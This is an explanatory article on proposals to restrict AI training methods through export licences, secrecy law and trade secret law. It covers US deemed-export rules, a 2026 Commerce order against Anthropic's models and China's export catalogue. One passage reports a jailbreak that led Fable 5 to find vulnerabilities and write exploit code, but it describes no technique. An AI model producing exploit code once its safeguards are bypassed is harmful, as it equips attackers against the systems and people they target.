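# Proposals to classify or export-control AI algorithmic knowledge

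## What AI knowledge is, and the three kinds of law that could restrict it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to modern AI systems: compute (the processing power of specialised chips), data and algorithms. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Some researchers and officials now propose restricting algorithms too, meaning the training methods, model designs and engineering know-how behind advanced AI. China already lists some AI techniques as controlled exports. The legal debate is most developed in the United States, where proposals range from export licences to a secrecy statute modelled on atomic energy law.

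### Algorithmic knowledge

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, defines "algorithmic insights" as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system, for instance by making it more capable or cheaper to run. Algorithmic knowledge means the same thing. The definition covers both the idea and the practical skill of making it work. It excludes chips, raw datasets and finished models. It also excludes public textbook knowledge, such as the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, unless a company has built that knowledge into something proprietary. A method for cleaning training data counts as algorithmic knowledge but the cleaned data does not, so the proposal in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) to stop US firms selling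 such data to Chinese labs addresses a related but separate problem.

Three well-known techniques show the range of AI algorithmic knowledge. The first is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language models called LSTMs processed text one word at a time and couldn't start a step until the previous one finished. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, which suits chips built to do many calculations in parallel.

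In 2022, DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" result on how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. Developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. Training smaller models on more text gave better results for the same money, and the core of the idea can be stated in one sentence.

Developers apply reinforcement learning from human feedback after the main training run. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who obtained this technique before it was published. The adversary would not have gained a new model to run, but could have improved every language model it later trained.

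Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who steals them can run that model the same day. A technique differs mainly in that someone who learns it can build a series of models, provided they also have the chips, data and engineers.

The two also differ in how easily a government or a company can keep control of them. Weights form a file that a company can hold on a few guarded servers, and chips are physical goods that customs officers can stop. The US has been able to apply export controls to both. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on the newest models of the AI company Anthropic. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the controls on the company's response to concerns about its Fable 5 model. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on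 sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in November the department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and added a licence requirement for five more. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that even weights can no longer be contained once a developer publishes them.

Algorithmic knowledge is harder to pin down because it can be in several places at once. The same training recipe may exist as code on a laptop, in an internal document and in the memories of a dozen engineers. Some techniques are too long to memorize, such as a complete training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But a technique doesn't have to be long to be valuable. Experts at a RAND workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer's could leak in a conversation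 at a party.

### How much the knowledge is worth

Researchers usually measure the value of algorithmic knowledge by the compute it saves. RAND reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, close to a threefold gain each year. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a statistical study of 231 models by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The estimate is loose, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold.

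Newer estimates have not narrowed the range. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year, with plausible values from 1.5 to 7.5. Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold and an 80% range of 2 to 50 in Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. At the top end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the cost of matching an existing model's capability falls, and its headline figure depends on subjective weights. These estimates partly measure different things. Tadepalli focuses mainly on the cost of running a model and Ho on the cost of training one, including the later stages that the 2012–2023 study ignored. The evidence supports little more precision than "several-fold a year".

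The source of the gains matters at least as much to anyone who wants to control them. Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the improvement, in which case "algorithmic progress" is partly a misnomer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and most of the rest to Chinchilla-style rebalancing. Its experiments were small, and Ho notes that the conclusion involves extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. If that conclusion holds, most of the measured gain came from two ideas that their inventors published, and a control that covered hundreds of lesser techniques but missed those two would have achieved very little.

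### Three bodies of law

Under export control, a government lists the items it is worried about, and anyone who wants to send one to certain countries or customers must first get a licence, which the government may grant, limit or refuse. Sending the item without a licence can bring fines or prison. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. These items can include know-how as well as goods. The rules apply to transfers, so a company may invent a listed technique and use it at home without a licence. It needs one only when it passes the technique abroad or, in what the rules call a "deemed export", to certain foreign nationals inside the country. Whoever makes the transfer is responsible for complying, whether that is a company,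 a university or a single engineer. The EAR does not cover information that is already public.

An official classifies information after deciding that its disclosure would damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it. Ordinary US classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it binds officials and contractors but normally doesn't cover a technique that a private lab discovers with its own money. Nuclear information is the main exception. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) explain in *AI Policy Levers* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information relevant to producing nuclear weapons is classified from birth. No official has to decide to classify it, and it doesn't matter who produced it. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, learned of at least two cases in which the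 government classified privately generated information under the Act. The Act bears on AI where a model might work out how to build a nuclear weapon, a problem Zhang and Henderson examine in *AI “Born Secret”?*, but it does not make AI techniques themselves secret. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Act as a precedent for a new statute that would let agencies classify AI research even when private researchers do the work.

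Trade secret law lets a company decide whether to keep its information secret, publish it or sell it. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others lack it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it from them. If someone steals the secret or breaches a confidence, for example an engineer who leaves for a competitor with the training code, the company can sue. Federal prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, with heavier penalties if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. The law applies to thieves, people who owe the company confidentiality and anyone who knowingly takes what they pass on. It does not restrict a rival who develops the same technique independently, or protect information that outsiders can obtain too easily. John Marsh, a trade secrets lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026),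 expects AI to increase the amount of information that is too easy to obtain to be protected.

### Two motives, five positions

One motive for restricting algorithmic knowledge is to keep a lead over a rival state, which in American writing nearly always means China. Fischer and colleagues, who surveyed the US government's options in 2021, wrote that export controls, investment limits and secrecy could each deny a rival insight into AI projects or weaken its ability to put AI to military use. Controls on chips strengthen the motive, because better methods can partly make up for missing hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading US systems on several benchmarks after training on roughly a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek's results are evidence of what good methods can do, but they don't prove that techniques leaked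 from American labs.

The other motive is to keep dangerous methods from spreading to anyone, including terrorists and reckless developers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments may need to limit the publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets for this reason. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. Their worry follows from the efficiency figures. Suppose a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is very expensive to train today. If efficiency triples each year, training an equally capable model in three years will take one twenty-seventh of the compute, and many more groups will be able to afford it.

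Mark and Scher appeal to both motives, as do many proposals, but the two motives justify different restrictions. A government concerned with its lead can let domestic firms and allies share a technique freely, but one concerned with misuse can't, because anyone can read a paper published in California. The techniques to restrict also differ. A new method for the main training run chiefly helps large companies and states with huge computing clusters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see more risk from small groups in methods applied after training, because a small team can use them cheaply on a model that anyone may download.

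A case from late 2026 mixes the two. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three leading AI companies told the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration privately asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. The research concerned codes, so it falls outside RAND's definition. Still, the episode suggests that officials will try to hold back research inside private labs when they find it alarming enough, whether or not a statute authorizes it.

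Governments, lawyers and researchers have arrived at five broad positions on what the law should do about algorithmic knowledge:

- Advocates of export licences would put important AI techniques on the control list, so that a company would need permission to share them abroad or with certain foreign employees at home.
- Supporters of a secrecy statute would have Congress make sensitive AI research secret by law, on the pattern of the Atomic Energy Act, whoever carries it out.
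- Those who favour investment rules would restrict the funding of AI companies across borders, on the ground that investors bring know-how with them or gain access to it.
- Those who would rely on trade secret law want companies to guard their own techniques, with courts and prosecutors to punish theft.
- Defenders of open research would leave scientists free to publish and teach AI techniques, because they expect openness to do more than secrecy for both progress and safety.

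## The case for export licences, including for foreign employees

Advocates of export licences want to close a gap in chip controls, since a Chinese lab short of chips can partly compensate with better methods. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2024, made the argument about finished AI systems. In a statement quoted in WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*, he said that BIS could stop the flow of advanced semiconductors to China but lacked clear legal authority over the systems those chips produce. According to his committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), a top American company could therefore sell its most powerful AI system to China without applying for a licence. The same reasoning applies to the methods behind the system, which would also help a buyer with every later model.

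Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a less familiar reason for controls. He told Jordan Schneider, in *Emergency Pod* (2026), that the United States needs a long lead over China because regulating AI at home is hard. The Biden administration spent a year discussing a single rule on AI exports. With a long lead, the United States could take its time over domestic rules and correct its mistakes, whereas if it were level with China it would regulate in a hurry or not at all.

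The law would need little change to cover methods. The EAR rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers technology as well as goods and software. The statute defines technology as information, tangible or not, that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A recipe for training a model seems to fit this definition. BIS could describe the recipe in a numbered entry on its control list and require a licence to send it to particular countries.

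Unlike a secrecy law, a licence can also be selective. BIS could let a company share a training method with a British partner but not with a Chinese one, or approve a single named engineer on condition that they see only part of the code. This is a strong argument for licences if the aim is to keep a lead over China, but a weak one if it is to prevent misuse.

Most people who have publicly argued for export licences had models in mind, and there is less support for licensing techniques. The software trade association SIIA (2024) pointed out that the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, had recommended controls on chips and chipmaking equipment but not on models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. That power would apply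 to domestic releases and would include no special rule for foreigners.

### The ENFORCE Act

McCaul, his fellow Republican John Moolenaar, and the Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild tried to settle the question of authority by statute. On 8 May 2024 they introduced the ENFORCE Act, *H.R. 8315* (2024), in the House. It would have allowed BIS to require licences for exporting "covered" AI systems and other emerging technologies that bear on national security, and to regulate what Americans do in connection with them. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* gives the example of requiring US labs to carry out security checks before they collaborate with labs linked to the Chinese military.

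The power over Americans' activities could have mattered more than the licences for controlling algorithmic knowledge. An American researcher who advises a foreign lab on its training runs may share only good judgement about what to try next, without handing over code, documents or any identifiable secret. A rule on Americans' activities would cover such help, which an export rule listing particular techniques could easily miss.

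The bill left BIS to define a covered system. Until then, according to Baker Botts' *Bipartisan Coalition of House Lawmakers Introduces Legislation*, the term would mainly have meant any system that showed, or "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to US national security and foreign policy. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objected that this might cover face recognition software for airports and banks, since armies can use it too. Another clause would have let BIS cover systems because of their "technical similarity" to dangerous ones, which might have included models still in development.

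SIIA argued that licences suit AI badly because engineers keep changing the systems. The objection has some force, though SIIA exaggerated how much a model changes between releases. It applies better to methods, since a lab may revise its training code daily, faster than BIS can issue licences.

Supporters replied that the bill restricted nothing by itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* described the bill as merely confirming that BIS's authority extended to the weights of covered systems. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 3 on 22 May 2024. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists no further action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

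### How a conversation becomes an export

Export licences for foreign employees depend on the deemed export rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes section 734.13(b) of the EAR, under which any release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule exists because an engineer who learns a technique in California can carry it home in memory.

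Suppose an engineer at a San Francisco lab shows and explains the unpublished code for a training run to a new colleague, a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The lab has to work through five steps to find out whether it needs a licence.

1. Is the material technology or source code that the EAR covers? The rule names source code separately, so the training code qualifies without any argument about what "technology" means. The spoken explanation can qualify as technology, since the definition includes intangible information. If the lab had already published the code, the EAR would not apply.

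2. Does the lab "release" it? BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. An hour's explanation does reveal it. A glimpse of the screen from across the room probably would not, and nor would a password to a code library that the colleague never opened.

3. Is the colleague a foreign person? Broadly, the term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it includes someone on a work visa. If the colleague later gets a green card, the lab can show them everything without a licence.

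4. Which country does the export go to? Here it is China, although nothing leaves San Francisco. If the colleague had emigrated and become a Canadian citizen, the export would go to Canada, since the rule looks to the most recent citizenship or permanent residency and not to the place of birth.

5. Would the lab need a licence to send the same code to that country? It would if the control list required one, or if BIS had told the lab so by letter. The US list has no general entry for AI training methods, and the Trump administration does not enforce the Biden-era entry on model weights. At present, then, the lab could normally hold the meeting without a licence. If BIS listed this kind of code and required a licence for China, the lab would have to apply first and wait for an answer.

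A new entry on the list would therefore stop companies from selling their methods abroad and, unless BIS wrote in an exemption, force every lab that used the listed technique to check the nationality of the people working on it. A lab could apply for licences, move some staff to other projects or keep them out of parts of the code. Universities would face the same choice for any listed work outside the exemption for research meant for publication. The American Action Forum notes that 83% of the doctorates that international students earned in the United States in 2021 were in science and engineering.

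Even officials who favour export controls have hesitated over applying them to foreign employees. McGuire recalled that the Biden administration exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the deemed export rule because of the likely effect on American business. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on model weights that applied to foreign staff would make it very hard for American labs to recruit the foreign researchers on whom their lead depends. A control on training code would presumably do the same, since those researchers write much of it. Advocates can answer that BIS may exempt employees it trusts, but the strength of the control would then depend on how well BIS and the labs can judge them.

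### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's June 2026 controls on Anthropic's newest models were the first to restrict access to an AI model, and they covered the company's own foreign employees.

The White House had just chosen a gentler approach. On 2 June it issued an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no mandatory licensing, according to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

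Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had regularly sent such letters to companies selling semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter was much broader, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person'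 wherever located", according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the directive. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey but that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

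The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they found the same vulnerabilities. Lutnick's letter did not mention the jailbreak. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

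The order restricted allies as much as rivals. Gizmodo reported in *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* that Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked for an exemption and President Trump refused. McGuire, who wants more export controls, called it insane that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let China get the chips used to make such models.

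Lutnick began to relax the order after two weeks. A second letter, dated 26 June and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to listed organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under control, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, including the licence requirement for deemed exports. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and the company restored access on 1 July.

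### Did Commerce have the power?

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether the department had first gone through the interagency and public notice process in the same section, and whether other public models had the same capability. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters did not require one. As S&P Global (2026) reported it, his answer dealt with such letters in general and did not settle whether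 section 4817 required something more.

The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk, but knows of no precedent for extending the provision to every foreign person. The regulation's list of countries would mean very little if Commerce could justify a licence requirement by saying that a user in Canada might pass the models' answers on to Russia, since the same could be said of almost any product.

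Commerce also had to treat the models as something the EAR controls. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not say which item the two models were required for. Rozenshtein, who considers the order's legal basis at least plausible, suggests that the models' answers might qualify as technology, for instance if they helped someone build software for cyberattacks. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick restricted the models by name and did not mention their answers.

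The hardest question for Commerce is whether letting someone use a model "releases" any technology. A user types a prompt and gets a reply, while the weights and code stay on the company's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that Lutnick's letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

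Commerce's best reply rests on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs have extracted its models' capabilities this way. Commerce can argue that if enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what a model can do, giving the rival access amounts to handing over the technology. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, describes the underlying difficulty as the capability crossing the border even though the technology stays in the country.

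The Harvard essay answers with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is converted into object code that computers can run but people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, much as a rival can use a model's answers to reproduce its abilities, a process called distillation. Yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that if sharing object code is not a release despite the possibility of reverse engineering, giving someone access to a model should not be one despite the possibility of distillation. The analogy isn't perfect, because labs have already used distillation at scale and the object code exception doesn't mention AI. Still, a model's user receives even less than a program's owner, who at least has a copy, so the critics have the stronger argument under the existing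 rules.

The June order restricted access to finished models, not to techniques. Someone who asks Fable 5 to repair a program does not learn how Anthropic trained the model. The critics' main argument would therefore be of little use to a lab that showed unpublished training code to a foreign engineer, because that is plainly a release. Commerce would probably have a stronger legal case for restricting a technique than it had for restricting access to a model, provided it could name the technique and say what the technique was required for.

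The practical lessons are less encouraging for advocates. Commerce could name Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic had just launched them, but a lab may use an unpublished technique for months without any official knowing it exists. Anthropic could also obey the order within hours by switching off a service, which would not work for techniques that a lab's foreign engineers already know. The order does show that Commerce can bring foreign employees under a licence requirement overnight, but two weeks later Commerce exempted Anthropic's staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Rozenshtein had warned from the start that such a control might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

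No court has ruled on any of this. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, brought the challenge. Legion is a US company that builds tools for trial lawyers and employs software developers in Canada. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA. In a filing quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), the company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in a comment reproduced in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American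 AI still faced the same threat.

At the July hearing in Congress, S&P Global reported, Kessler said companies now understood that BIS could restrict their models if they stayed out of the voluntary reviews. As a more orderly approach, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish an entry on its control list stating which technical features of a model require a licence, so that every developer would work under the same public rule. The entry would go in 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS has not yet classified permanently.

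## China's export controls on AI techniques

China has restricted exports of certain AI techniques since August 2020, when it added personalised recommendation, the method behind TikTok's video feed, to a catalogue of controlled technologies. In October 2026 it proposed 23 more AI entries, some covering the engineering behind very large training runs. The American order against Anthropic applied to two finished models, so China's catalogue is the better guide to what happens when a state puts export controls on methods.

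Chinese officials and commentators give two main reasons for the controls, which resemble the motives behind the American proposals. The first is to prevent misuse. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) quote a commerce ministry spokesperson who warned that non-state actors could use AI that writes malicious code to attack power grids, defence systems and other sensitive targets. The second is to keep valuable technology at home. Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China used to depend on imported technology but now exports its own, and needs to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". The ministry calls the 2026 revision routine and says it "does not target any specific country", according to China Daily's *Draft revision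 aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

### How the catalogue works

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly maintain the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which dates from 2001. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) is a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the July 2025 version. The first part of the catalogue has 23 entries for technologies that nobody may export, including rare earth refining and the making of Xuan paper, a soft paper for calligraphy. The second part has 109 entries for technologies that a company may export with permission.

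Each entry has a number, a name and a set of "control points" that describe the technology. The first two digits of the number give the year the ministries listed the technology, and the last letter is J for prohibited or X for restricted. The main AI techniques come under 086501X, "information processing technology", a restricted entry from 2008. One of its control points covers AI interfaces designed for Chinese and for ethnic minority languages. Another covers personalised recommendation and lists its parts, such as learning a user's preferences, detecting them in real time and matching them to content. The 2025 revision did not change these points and dealt mostly with batteries and lithium.

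The licensing procedure is in separate regulations on technology imports and exports. It has two stages:

1. The exporter applies to the commerce department of its province, which reviews the trade side of the export while the science and technology department reviews the technology. They have 30 working days. If they agree, the exporter receives a letter of intent, and only then may it start substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer.
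2. Once the two companies have signed a contract, the exporter submits it and applies for the licence itself. The contract takes effect when the authorities issue the licence.

The first stage gives officials a say before the parties have agreed on a price. An American company, by contrast, can usually negotiate first and apply for its licence later.

China also has no obvious equivalent of the American deemed export rule. Xie and Huang report that the ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Explaining a listed method to a foreign engineer in a Beijing lab's own office would not clearly meet that test.

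The catalogue is separate from China's controls on dual-use items, meaning goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. Those controls are based on the Export Control Law of 2020 and regulations that took effect in December 2024, and according to Chambers (2026) they claim jurisdiction over some transactions outside China. According to a newsletter by the consultancy Trivium, reposted on the site Personal Learnings, the dual-use system is the one Beijing has used to retaliate against the United States, for instance by restricting critical minerals. The catalogue covers civilian technology and gets far less attention abroad, though its best-known use was in a dispute with Washington.

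### The TikTok algorithm

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, to sell the app's American business within 90 days. Microsoft and Oracle were among the interested buyers. On 28 August, two weeks after the order, the Chinese ministries published their first revision of the catalogue since 2008, effective immediately. They added AI techniques including interactive interfaces such as speech recognition, automated marking of exams, and "personalised information push services" based on data analysis. The last describes TikTok's feed, which picks videos according to what each user watches, skips and shares.

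The ministries did not mention TikTok, but the next day Xinhua published an interview with Cui Fan, a trade professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, who said that ByteDance might now need a licence and should seriously consider suspending the sale talks. ByteDance said it would strictly comply with the new rules. In September it turned down Microsoft and proposed a partnership with Oracle and Walmart. Oracle would be able to inspect TikTok's source code, but ByteDance would not transfer any algorithm. ByteDance also applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau for an export licence. The partnership never went ahead, because American courts blocked Trump's restrictions on the app and President Biden later revoked them.

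The algorithm became the main obstacle again in 2024, when Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban on the app. The law also barred the new owner from cooperating with ByteDance on running a recommendation algorithm. ByteDance could comply by transferring the algorithm, but only with Beijing's permission. In its lawsuit challenging the law, TikTok said the Chinese government "would not permit a divestment of the recommendation engine". The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

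Beijing then made its permission part of a wider negotiation. A deal was nearly complete in April 2025, but China withheld its approval after Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods. Trump told reporters that Beijing would have approved it in 15 minutes if he had cut the tariffs a little. The two governments agreed on a framework in Madrid that September. Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said the framework included licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property.

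The deal closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture, while ByteDance kept 19.9%. The joint venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. Trump thanked President Xi Jinping for approving the arrangement.

A recommendation system consists of a design, written in code, and a large set of numbers learned from users' behaviour. Retraining it on American data replaces the numbers but can leave the design unchanged. ByteDance therefore appears to have kept ownership of its technique while letting an American company use it. While the deal was under discussion, John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the ENFORCE Act and chair of the House committee on China, objected that a licence might leave the new company dependent on ByteDance. The drawback for China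 was that the joint venture's engineers would presumably have to learn a good deal about the code to retrain and maintain it. Neither side published the licence terms, so it is hard to say how much of the code they can see.

### The draft of October 2026

The ministries had meanwhile started work on many more AI entries. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials discussed restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, people in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls. Chinese labs risked losing the many foreign users they had won by letting developers download and adapt their models.

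On 16 October the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) published a draft with the science ministry that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) counts 14 proposed bans and 26 proposed restrictions across the three fields. The most detailed account of the AI thresholds is by Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine *South Wind Window*. The main AI entries are these:

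| Field | Export banned | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Core technology of models trained on China's "core data" | Core technology of models trained on "important data", or of models that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten |
| Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) | High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Agents above certain thresholds, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once or choosing accurately among at least 200 software tools |
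| Cybersecurity | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Computing clusters | None | High-speed connections, fault tolerance and scheduling for clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips |
| Chips | None | Design of some advanced processors, flash storage and memory |

"Core data" and "important data" are the two most sensitive categories in Chinese data law. Core data includes data related to national security or the most important parts of the economy.

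The cluster entries come closest to algorithmic knowledge as RAND defines it. When 10,000 chips train one model for weeks, some will fail, and the developer needs software that detects failures and resumes the run without losing much work. A company can learn to do this well only by running large clusters or by getting the method from someone who has. The large-model entries fit that definition less directly because they identify a technique by the size or ranking of the model it produced.

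The ministries are becoming stricter about cybersecurity technology. Since 2020 the catalogue has required a licence for technology that discovers software vulnerabilities or compiles and injects malicious code. The draft would move AI that generates malicious code to the prohibited part, where no licence is available. This entry fits the misuse argument better than the other AI entries do, since a ban without exceptions would give a government little to bargain with.

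### Using a model, moving it abroad and publishing it

Foreign customers would not need Beijing's permission to use a restricted Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface, and neither would the company providing the service. The ministry also excludes small versions of a model that run on a user's own device. According to Xie and Huang, it reasons that the technology stays in China. In the United States, the June order to Anthropic left open whether remote access requires permission.

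Setting up a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export. If a Chinese company installed one in a Saudi customer's data centre, for example, it would need a licence, because the customer might be able to examine or copy the model. If the company ran the model on its own cloud servers in Saudi Arabia, it could qualify for an automatic licence. Rong adds that a company would need a licence to build a complete 10,000-chip cluster for a foreign customer, or to hand over the source code of the software that manages one.

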